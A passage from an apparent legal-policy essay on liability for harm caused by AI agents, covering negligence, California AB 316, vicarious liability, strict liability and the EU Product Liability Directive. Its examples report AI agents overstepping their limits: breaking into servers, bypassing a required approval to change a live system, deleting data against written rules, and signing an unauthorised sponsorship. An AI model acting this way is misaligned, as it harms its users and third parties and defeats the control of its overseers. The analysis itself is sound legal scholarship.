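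The paper applies this to an agent that trades for its owner and steals from other people's accounts. The owner could easily have imagined that a trading agent would cause financial losses, even if it might never have imagined theft. On this reasoning, much of the unpredictability people attribute to agents concerns only how the harm happens, which does not excuse anyone.

In Alice's case the argument is harder to make, because it depends on how a court describes the type of loss. If the type is "financial loss", an assistant with a credit card was always capable of causing it. If it is "loss from a break-in at a company that the user never asked the assistant to attack", Y has a decent argument that it was unforeseeable. The group thought that a court could regard hacking as an abnormal escalation for software that books restaurants. I doubt courts will accept that description for long,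 since they judge foreseeability by what people knew at the time. One member already knew of a coding agent that bypassed a required approval and changed a live system because the head of engineering was off work in another time zone. OpenAI then disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. A firm that released a similar assistant today would have trouble arguing that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

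Some members of the group went further and argued that everybody knows agents behave unexpectedly, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable and whoever releases an agent accepts the risk. This argument supports a duty of care, because a firm that sells a product it knows to be erratic cannot claim it thought the product harmless, but it doesn't show that the type of harm was foreseeable. "Something unexpected" is not a type of harm. If it were, every loss would be foreseeable and the limit on liability would disappear. The group recognized this and concluded that foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody could name a definite type of harm.

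A deeper difficulty with the reply is that foreseeing a harm is not the same as being careless about it. Surgeons foresee that some patients will die, but they are not negligent when a patient dies despite proper treatment. To establish fault from foreseeable unpredictability, Z would have to argue that Y should never have given a restaurant-booking assistant free access to the internet. Z can make that argument because, as IMDA notes, the degree of autonomy can be a design choice. Courts are more used to asking whether a firm should have added a safeguard than whether it should have sold a less ambitious product, but this seems to me Z's best negligence claim.

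### When everyone was careful

Suppose that Z's argument fails and a court finds that every firm took reasonable care. The group conceded that the break-in could have happened even then. Under negligence law, Z would recover nothing, and neither would the strangers who lost money to identity thieves. The group also accepted that when an agent causes a truly unforeseeable type of harm, no one may be liable, and whether those who suffer the loss should bear it becomes a question of policy. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly asks practising lawyers whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

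Defenders of fault can answer that negligence has always worked this way. If a careful driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a parked car, the car's owner usually bears the loss or claims on insurance, because there is no good reason to shift the loss from one innocent party to another. The analogy is weak because the driver neither foresaw the heart attack nor profited from it, whereas Y chose to release the assistant, knew that it sometimes did strange things and earned money from it. Z had no say in the matter.

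The gap left by harms that are nobody's fault can shrink. Reasonable care is whatever a careful firm would do with the methods available, so the standard rises as the methods improve. The runtime monitor that Zhang and colleagues built prevented most two-update failures but added some delay, and it was a research prototype. If such monitors become cheap and common, a court could hold that an operator without one is careless, and therefore liable for some harms that are nobody's fault today. Courts would raise the standard one lawsuit at a time, though, and the first victims would go uncompensated in the meantime.

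### Yao's framework and the trip to Davos

The doctrines so far concern what each firm did before the harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) instead examines the interaction between a person and an agent to find the point where the agent departed from its assigned task. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared planning, but its legal content comes from old rules about people who work for or advise others.

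The leading example comes from a New York Times report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

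To classify the harmful step, Yao would have a court check the log of the interaction for four things:

- whether the person had set a general goal;
- whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connected that goal to the harmful step;
- whether the step fell within the permissions granted;
- whether it was high-risk, for instance irreversible or legally binding, and went ahead without confirmation.

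Heyneman did set the goal that the sponsorship served, so Yao applies the *control test*. An employer who directs how work is done is generally liable for an employee's wrongs, while a customer who asks only for a result is generally not liable for an independent contractor's methods. Heyneman asked for a result and the agent chose the method, so he should not bear the loss unless he knowingly authorized the agent to make such commitments. In that case, a court could assign part of the fault to him.

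Yao also applies the law of *professional reliance* when an agent advises and a person acts. Lawyers who file cases invented by a chatbot are at fault if the product warned them to check its output, but the developer may be liable if the product presented the cases as real authorities. When the agent abandons the person's goal for another, Yao applies the rule of *frolic and detour*. An employer is liable for an employee's small departures from the job (detours), but not when the employee leaves the job for their own purposes (a frolic). Likewise, a user is not liable for an agent's frolic.

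These rules cause trouble when they require somebody else to pay. The law can excuse a customer or employer partly because the human contractor or wandering employee is personally liable, but an AI agent has no money. For a frolic, Yao moves the liability to the developer under strict product liability, which is not a fault rule. For Davos, Yao concludes that if the system had no spending cap or confirmation step, "the developer, tool provider, or deployer" may be liable. The loss has to be divided among those same firms, and the control test cannot help divide it because it only compares Heyneman with everyone else.

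So the framework mostly divides loss between the user and the firms behind the agent, taken together, although Yao acknowledges that treating alignment failures as foreseeable in general leaves open how to split fault among several parties. The result for Alice is clear and sensible. She owes nothing, because she set a lawful goal and the assistant chose a high-risk method without asking. The framework does not settle whether Y or the model developer should have stopped the assistant.

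The framework could be more useful combined with Yao's proposed standard of care, which asks for confirmation before high-risk acts, honest signals of uncertainty, periodic checks against the user's goal and tamper-evident logs. If a safeguard was missing, a court could start with IMDA's table of control to identify which firm could have installed it. A system provider or payment service, for example, can impose a spending cap, but a model developer usually cannot. The Davos case is a limited guide because the agent's user bore the loss and the dispute was partly about whether a contract bound him. Z, by contrast, had no dealings with Alice's assistant that it could have refused.

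### What California and Colorado have enacted

Two American states have passed statutes that keep liability based on fault. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect at the start of 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that others were at fault. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

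The statute creates no new liability. In practice, it stops a firm from treating the agent as another wrongdoer, so the blame has to go to people and firms. Without it, a defendant might ask a jury to put half the blame on the software, which cannot pay. Y can still argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. The statute forbids the defence that "the AI did it on its own" but allows the defence that "we could not have foreseen that the AI would do it", and these are similar enough that good lawyers will spend a lot of time arguing over the difference.

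The wording may also leave out some tool providers. If a firm like Railway were sued over what an outside agent did through its interface, it could argue that it had not developed, modified or used the AI. It could then raise the defence that the agent's maker and user have lost.

Colorado has a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers, but only for discrimination involving automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. When somebody sues under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as introduced, has the court divide fault between the two "based on their relative fault for the violation". A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The legislature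 amended the bill before the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, but Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the same main features in the signed version, including a ban on contracts that indemnify a firm for its own discrimination. The act covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. It gives victims no new right to sue, according to the legislature's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

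A rejected job applicant who wins such a case probably cannot make the employer cover a bankrupt developer's share. The act creates no joint and several liability. Colorado's general law has barred it since 1986 except where defendants consciously acted together, according to *Joint and Several Liability Reform* by ATRA, an association that campaigns for limits on lawsuits.

The rule would not help Z, whose loss has nothing to do with discrimination, but it shows that a legislature can write a fault-based split between developers and deployers in a few lines. A rule that short leaves much to the court, since the bill as introduced gives no formula for comparing a developer's poor testing with an employer's poor supervision.

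### The White House position

The federal government has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new regulation, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

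Bessent's sentence doesn't quite match existing law, because negligence makes creators liable only for what they build carelessly. It also leaves unclear which of several creators Bessent means. Stanciuc also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it and still leave nobody liable under present law. One reason is that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when the agent chose the attack.

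Some members of Congress evidently share the worry. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. Liability would still depend on fault, and Z would have a clearer claim against the model developer. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would remove the fault requirement by holding developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

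### Agents that choose other agents

Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that all these rules are designed for one agent at the end of one chain of command, in which a developer builds the agent, a deployer installs it and a user directs it. In newer systems, one company's agent may hand part of a job to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's, without any person having chosen that combination. The deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

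She argues that rules that hold a principal liable for an agent require someone to have authorised the act, and here the authorisation fades along the chain of agents. AB 316 bars the defence that the AI caused the harm, but in her view it does not specify which of the three companies loses that defence. She adds that the rules on joint wrongdoers could apply in theory, but a court would have no basis for dividing the fault without a record of what passed between the agents.

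AB 316 covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm, so if a victim sues all three companies over their agents, none of them can use the excuse that the AI acted autonomously. Negligence also doesn't require one defendant to have directed another. The two companies whose salt water killed the fish in Texas had no common plan, and two careless drivers who collide and injure a pedestrian have usually never met. A firm can also be careless about how agents are combined without choosing the exact combination. If it lets its agent hire any other agent it finds, with no list of approved agents and no limit on the authority its agent passes along, it has made a choice that a court can judge.

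Her point about records still holds despite this reply, because a court cannot compare the care taken by three firms if it cannot tell what their agents did. She would require a log at every handover and an identity for each agent that can be traced to its developer. She also suggests that legislators might presume the developer of the coordinating agent to be primarily responsible unless that developer shows otherwise, so that a victim would at least know which firm to pursue first.

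The objection is also stronger against Colorado's rule than against California's. Colorado's bill, as introduced, counts the maker of a component as a developer if the component is meant for use in a covered system, but excludes the maker if someone integrated the component without the maker's actual knowledge. When one agent picks another in the middle of a job, the second agent's maker often won't know, so it could be left out of the division of fault even if its agent was badly made.

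## The case for holding the deployer responsible

A business usually starts the first agent in a chain, however many others join later. A simple rule would make that business, the deployer, pay victims whenever its agent causes harm, and leave it to recover what it can from its suppliers. Victims would not have to compare the care taken by three firms they may never have heard of.

A travel agency with ten employees might rent an agent to find rooms for customers stranded by cancelled flights. The agency would choose the task, give the agent its customers' details and a company card, and keep the commission on every room. If the agent booked forty rooms at a guesthouse by mistake, the reservations would show the agency's name but not whose model chose the rooms.

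The commission matters because it is unfair for a business to keep the gains from an activity and leave strangers with its losses. Permissions matter for prevention because access usually determines how much damage an agent can do. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it held. A deployer that gives its agent a card with a $500 limit has capped the loss on that card at $500, whatever the model does. The guesthouse also needs to be able to tell whom to sue, or its right to sue is of little use.

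### Vicarious liability

The rule of frolic and detour, which Yao applies to agents, is part of the law of *vicarious liability*. That law makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee carefully. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had published the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company. Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers to book the class she wanted, rather than for any purpose of its own, so a human assistant who did the same would more plausibly be acting in the course of the job than the auditor was.

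An employer's liability for an employee's wrongs extends to software only by analogy, because it depends on the employee being liable. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe the injured person a duty or commit a civil wrong for which the deployer must answer. Agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf, does not strictly apply either, because the relationship requires the agent's consent. The law firm FKKS nevertheless expects American courts to borrow from agency law by asking whether the deployer authorised the conduct. Evidence of authority could include settings and permissions, a habit of letting similar actions pass, or a decision to keep the benefits of an unauthorised act. This test works better for purchases and promises than for break-ins, which hardly any business authorises.

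A legislature could fix the analogy by making the deployer liable whenever its agent does something that would be a wrong if an employee did it. Y would then owe Z compensation even if it had tested the assistant carefully. Reed and colleagues are wary of such comparisons. They note that the law does not make people absolutely responsible for human agents or for machines, and that an AI agent is less predictable than an employee. It may mistake a correlation for a cause, or take risks that the business using it would have refused. This unpredictability makes it harder to blame the deployer for any particular accident, but it is also a reason to consider carefully whether to deploy the agent.

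Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, compare AI systems to dogs. They would classify a system by how dangerous it is and whether it has an accountable owner, according to Farrar (2026) in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, would be a Pomeranian, and the city would have to compensate anyone it harmed. A dog is a better comparison than an employee in one respect, because its owner can be liable even though the dog is not a legal person. But a dog usually has one owner, whereas for riskier systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients, Farrar mentions both hospitals and manufacturers as possible payers and gives no rule for choosing between them.

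### Accepting the model's suggestion

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Burgess bases his argument on Promise Theory, an account of how independent parts cooperate, rather than on a comparison with employees or dogs. The theory's basic rule is that no part can make a promise on behalf of another. A part that receives something can always decline it, so the power to choose lies with the receiver, which Burgess calls the *downstream* party.

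In a program like Codex, the model can only recommend a tool call. Even a bad recommendation has no effect until the agent software accepts it and activates the tool. Burgess concludes that the agent's owner has "the ultimate responsibility" for what the agent does.

But other parties are downstream too. A tool receives the agent's request, and Burgess holds that whoever configured the tool is responsible for allowing access. By that reasoning, Railway is also responsible for the PocketOS deletion, because its interface accepted the request. Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain, which would make Alice responsible too. Each of them could have refused, and the principle does not determine how much each should pay.

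"Accepting" also sounds more deliberate than it is, because a typical agent program runs the calls the model recommends without anybody reading them. Burgess could fairly answer that running them unread is itself a choice, but the firm that wrote the program made much of that choice, and the travel agency only rented the program. Burgess allows for some of this. He expects that tracing responsibility will lead to a compromise more often than to a single culprit, and that evidence of negligent policies could shift the balance.

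### An airline, a browser and a hammer

The best-known decision against a deployer concerns bad advice from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the law firm Lerners, the reply linked to a page that stated the opposite rule, but Moffatt did not open it. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed C$880.

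In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This means failing to take reasonable care that a statement is accurate when somebody will rely on it. Law360 reports that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that idea and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. Business Law Today puts the damages at about $650, plus interest and fees.

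*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* gives only limited support to deployer liability. In a mailing-list exchange among legal scholars (Low, 2024), Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada had raised a contractual defence without producing the relevant part of the contract. More importantly, the tribunal found the airline itself careless, so it did not decide who pays when a business has tested its chatbot properly. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on the chatbot's answer, unlike Z.

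Few courts have ruled on AI agents that take actions rather than just answer questions. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. According to FKKS, the court thought Amazon would likely prove that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The users' consent therefore did not protect the company behind the agent, which is encouraging for anyone in Z's position. But Comet was doing what Perplexity intended, so the case did not involve an accident. It has also gone on to the federal appeals court.

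Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, compared an AI agent to a hammer and would hold the person who wielded it responsible. He was speaking at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, in answer to a question about an OpenAI agent's hacking of an Australian government website. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his remarks at length. Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own and argued that audit trails show "they were instructed to go do things and they did it".

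Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, interprets Ferguson as saying that a company is responsible for its own agents. But Ferguson was answering a question about an AI developer running its own agent, so he didn't have to choose between developer and deployer. His comparison to a hammer also fits Alice's case poorly, because she told the assistant to book a class and to ask before doing anything drastic, and it did something else.

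Ferguson's earlier position better supports holding the deployer responsible. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Brinsa recounts his view that the supplier of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. On that view, the customer is responsible for most misuse. None of this is binding law, and all 13 cases the FTC had brought under its Operation AI Comply by August 2026 concerned marketing claims, according to Nair's *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* (2026). The agency has since opened an investigation into agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z could not sue under the FTC Act in any case, because only the agency can enforce it.

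### When the supplier is the deployer's agent

One American lawsuit shows that liability for a deployer's decisions can extend to its supplier. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which provides hiring software to employers, over job applications that its system had screened. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the applicants' employer. The court let the case proceed because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to the law firm Akin. That would make Workday the employers' agent, and the federal discrimination statutes count such an agent as an employer, according to another firm, Maynard Nexsen.

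"Agent" has its legal meaning here. Workday is a company that can consent, be sued and pay, so the court did not have to extend the law to cover software. However, the theory depends on how those statutes define an employer, so Z could not use it to bring an ordinary negligence claim against the developer of Alice's model.

*Mobley* also weakens the argument that victims can most easily identify the deployer. Someone rejected by dozens of employers through the same system may find it easier to sue Workday than to sue every employer. Control was also divided, since Workday designed the screening while some employers could switch the AI features on or off, according to Midpage's summary of the 2025 ruling.

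That May 2025 ruling gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Workday said in its filings that its system had been used to reject about 1.1 billion applications, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. By early July 2026, Judge Rita Lin had largely denied the company's latest attempt to dismiss amended claims (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). The court has also ordered Workday to list every company that uses its AI hiring tools. As of late July, however, nobody had ruled on the facts (Flanagan, 2026, *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself*), so Workday may still owe nothing.

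### A guesthouse with no rooms and no guests

The hardest test for the deployer view is a chain in which every part works as intended. Suppose the travel agency's agent requests rooms from another firm's booking agent. While it waits for an answer, the booking agent places free one-hour holds on any rooms it finds, which the guesthouse's website allows. The travel agency's agent rejects the rooms as too expensive and repeats its request every hour. On a busy Saturday, the two agents keep all twenty of the guesthouse's rooms on hold until midnight and book none, costing the guesthouse $3,000.

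The agency's owner had never heard of the booking agent. She cannot inspect the model, and she tested the system on cases where it found rooms. Reed and colleagues observe that even a supplier that knows of a risk may keep quiet about it for commercial reasons.

The repaired version of vicarious liability would not help the guesthouse. An employee who telephoned a booking service every hour, unaware that the service was holding rooms, would have done nothing wrong, so the agency would not be liable. To make the agency pay, the law would have to go further than an employer's vicarious liability and hold the agency liable for losses its AI agent causes even when a person doing the same thing would be blameless.

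Whether the law should go further depends partly on the victim. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. The guesthouse is like the patient because it had no say in the agency's choice, which favours shifting the loss to somebody who did. But Herbosch also argues that AI poses distinct problems for liability law in complex systems and in cases of *benefit externalization*, where much of the gain from an AI system goes to people other than the firm using it. A stranded family may value a bed at midnight far more than the agency values its commission. If the agency must pay for every loss but receives only a small part of the gain, it may stop using an agent that does more good than harm.

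The best reply is that the agency could have limited the damage without understanding the holds. It could have confined the agent to a few named hotel sites, capped the number of searches, or kept using the telephone. It can refuse a supplier that will not disclose which outside agents its product calls. It can also buy insurance and try to recover the $3,000 from its suppliers under contract. The guesthouse could do little of this, because it did not know the agency had deployed an agent.

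This argument is persuasive when comparing the agency with the guesthouse, but less so when comparing the agency with the firm that built its agent. That firm wrote the rule to keep asking, sells the same product to other agencies, and could protect every guesthouse by changing the rule once. A deployer can also use only the limits its suppliers offer, as PocketOS found with Railway's tokens. A ten-person business that accepts a supplier's standard terms may have no right to recover anything from the supplier, and a large enough claim would bankrupt the business before the victim was fully paid.

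The case for making the deployer pay the victim first is therefore much stronger than the case for making it bear the whole loss. Reed and colleagues take a similar position on regulation. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible while holding developers and integrators to account for the risks they help create. Under such a rule, the guesthouse would have one claim against a business it can name. The agency would then have to pursue the firms that wrote the retry rule and placed the holds, and under existing law each could answer that its software had worked as designed.

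## The case for liability without fault

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. The defense that the software worked as designed, which is a good answer to a negligence claim, is therefore much weaker. Supporters disagree about who should pay. Some would choose the model developer, because it shapes how the model behaves in every product. Others would make several firms in the chain liable together, with one compensating the victim at once and then recovering what it can from the rest.

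Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether firms should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. It also describes an incident in Australia that closely resembles Alice's case. A man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took somebody else's place. If every firm behind the agent had taken reasonable care, the person who lost the place would have no claim in negligence but might have one under strict liability.

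### The developer as least-cost avoider

The *least-cost avoider* is the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If that party must pay for accidents, it will prevent those that cost less to prevent than to pay for, so no court has to decide how much care was reasonable.

Herbosch argues that the party best placed to prevent harm from AI agents is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. Suppose 500 firms build assistants on one model, and the model sometimes ignores instructions to ask before acting. This causes $20 million of harm a year, or $40,000 per firm. The developer could train away most of this behavior for $2 million a year. Each firm could instead build an approval screen for $50,000 a year, or $25 million in total. If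 the firms bear the losses, none will build the screen, because it costs more than it saves. If the developer bears the losses, it will spend the $2 million on training, because that costs less than the harm it prevents.

A court applying the Learned Hand test could find that the developer should have paid for a safer training method, but only if a victim could prove that the method existed and roughly what it cost. A developer that must pay for harm regardless of fault has a reason to look for such methods before anyone sues.

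Herbosch adds that developers can spread the cost through their prices. A $100,000 loss comes to $50 per subscriber for a firm with 2,000 subscribers and one cent per subscriber for a developer with ten million.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from something the developer doesn't control. In the PocketOS deletion, the cheapest safeguard was probably the undo period that Railway later added. In the guesthouse example, the firm that wrote the hourly retry rule could have changed it in an afternoon. The developer could make such safeguards a condition of using its model, but it would first have to know they were missing.

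Herbosch also makes an exception where users understand the risk. If a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool while knowing its error rate, Herbosch sees little sense in holding only the developer accountable. He thinks users should answer for harm to the extent that they could make an informed choice, and developers should give them the information to do so. An error rate for break-ins would not have helped Alice much in making that choice, even if Y had published one.

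### Whether a model that passes its tests can be defective

The most developed form of strict liability for manufacturers is product liability, which makes them pay for harm from defective products. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable however careful it was.
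- A *design defect* affects every copy. Courts usually decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative.
- A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a risk they needed to know about.

Language models fit these categories badly. All customers of a hosted model use the same one, so a customer rarely gets a defective copy. Herbosch notes that most harmful outputs result from training and that courts usually treat them as design defects. The court then asks whether the developer could reasonably have made a safer model, which is close to asking whether the developer was careful. This makes liability much less strict, so Herbosch wants courts to treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect.

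Suppose the model in Alice's assistant is instructed to ask before acting, and it obeys 999 times out of 1,000. The developer measured this rate and warned Y about it. The model performs as well in Y's product as it did in the tests, so it has no manufacturing defect. Z could still claim that the design was defective, but would have to show that a better design was available.

The American rule on components makes Z's claim against the developer even harder. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, the maker of a sound component is not liable merely because another firm built it into an unsafe product. If tyres are safe up to 100 miles an hour, their maker isn't liable when a car company fits them to a racing car. The component maker can be liable if it took a substantial part in the integration and the integration made the product defective. A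 developer that only sells access to a model is in much the same position as the tyre maker, but a developer whose engineers helped Y design the assistant may not be.

The finished assistant can be defective even if the model is not. A model that disobeys once in a thousand times may be acceptable for drafting emails, but a product that lets it use a credit card online arguably needs to pause risky actions. The defect would then lie in the combination, and Y would pay because Y sold it. This argument doesn't cover the two agents that blocked the guesthouse's rooms, because one called the other in the middle of a job and nobody had sold them as a combination.

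Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially for model developers. The component rule is plausibly one. Under it, a developer may have more control than anyone else over a model's behavior and still escape liability, because the behavior becomes dangerous only in another firm's product.

American courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but that was one trial court's ruling at an early stage of the case.

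### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law will soon explicitly treat software as a product, under Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law written mainly for physical goods. As IMDA notes, the directive will cover AI systems that firms place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It applies to software used over the internet as well as installed software, but not to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

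Even if everything in Alice's case had happened in Europe, the directive would probably give nobody any money. Only human beings can claim, which excludes Z. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, even if the data is also used privately. The assistant leaked the strangers' documents without destroying them, and the strangers' losses to the thieves were purely financial. PocketOS could not use the directive either, because it is a company and lost business data.

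If the break-in had also destroyed a stranger's family photographs, and she had paid a specialist €3,000 to recover them, the directive would apply.

| Issue | Rule in the directive | The stranger's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The product's manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer integrated and that made the product defective | Y, and the model developer if the model was defective. The browser tool worked properly, so its provider is probably safe |
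| What counts as a defect | The court considers foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products used with this one | An assistant for daily errands should not break into servers |
| Proof | The claimant proves defect, damage and causation, but can obtain evidence from the defendant. Several presumptions help her | A break-in during an ordinary booking looks like an obvious malfunction, which creates a presumption of defect |
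| Defences | No one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A component maker can also blame the design of the finished product | Y would rely on the first defence, the developer on both |
| Several liable firms | Each owes the victim the whole loss and can seek recovery from the others | She can collect the €3,000 from Y, or from the developer if it is liable |
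| Disclaimers | No contract can limit what the victim recovers | Y's terms of use make no difference |

Two other presumptions would help her if the malfunction were less obvious. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a valid order. It must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her version is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

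The rule about other products matters most for composition failures. A developer cannot rely only on tests of the model by itself if it could foresee that customers would connect the model to browsers and payment tools. On this point the directive is more generous to victims than the American component rule, though the defence for component makers partly offsets this. If Y built no hold on risky actions, the developer will say the defect lay in Y's design. Even if the developer wins that argument, Y must still compensate the stranger, because Y cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing to the developer's contribution.

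The defence based on scientific knowledge fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if Y did not. After the Hugging Face break-in, a firm releasing a similar assistant in 2027 would struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable. Member states may also remove this defence under certain conditions.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made fault claims easier, including for businesses. According to Herbosch, it would have presumed a link between a defendant's proven fault and the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. Z falls into one of those gaps because, as a business, it must prove both fault and causation under national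 law.

### American proposals that would reach the developer directly

A recent US discussion draft, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, would avoid much of the argument about defects. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Act in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of it concerns safety testing and the government's power to stop dangerous models, and most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

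This describes Alice's case almost exactly, since Z and the strangers are third parties and nobody intended the break-in. If the final text requires no proof of fault or defect, as the description suggests, Z and the strangers could seek compensation directly from the model developer.

The guesthouse would have more trouble under this clause, because the two agents searched for rooms and held them as their makers had set them up to do. Each action was intended, even though nobody meant to fill the guesthouse with phantom guests. A court could read "unintended actions" as covering only conduct that departs from instructions, in which case the clause would not cover the purest composition failures. Lawmakers could avoid this by referring to unintended harm instead, though the developer would then pay for mistakes in workflows it had never seen.

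Representative Trahan's no-fault draft is called the CLAIM Act (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would extend product liability to AI systems and let private parties sue developers for defective design or failure to warn (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*). A deployer could be liable for misusing or modifying the system, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). The travel agency would probably welcome the dismissal rule, since it could leave the lawsuit to a bigger firm. The guesthouse might not, because it would have to prove a defect in technology it had never bought.

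Courts could also apply the older rule on *abnormally dangerous* activities. Weil compares the development of frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. People who do these things pay for the harm they cause even if they are careful, because the activities are uncommon and remain risky despite precautions. The comparison is more convincing for training a model that can break into servers than for using an agent to book a fitness class, which millions of people may soon do.

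IMDA's group was similarly divided over *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The case made landowners strictly liable when they bring something dangerous onto their land and it escapes. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled such an escape, while others were reluctant to call an agent a dangerous thing.

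### One firm pays first and the rest contribute

The second version of strict liability covers a defined set of firms instead of the developer alone. The group suggested that these firms, such as the model developer, system provider and deployer, could be liable from the start. Z could claim its whole $100,000 from any of them, and they would divide the cost afterwards in contribution proceedings. Because those proceedings could take a long time, the law could name one firm to pay first, so that a business in the chain bears the delay instead of the victim.

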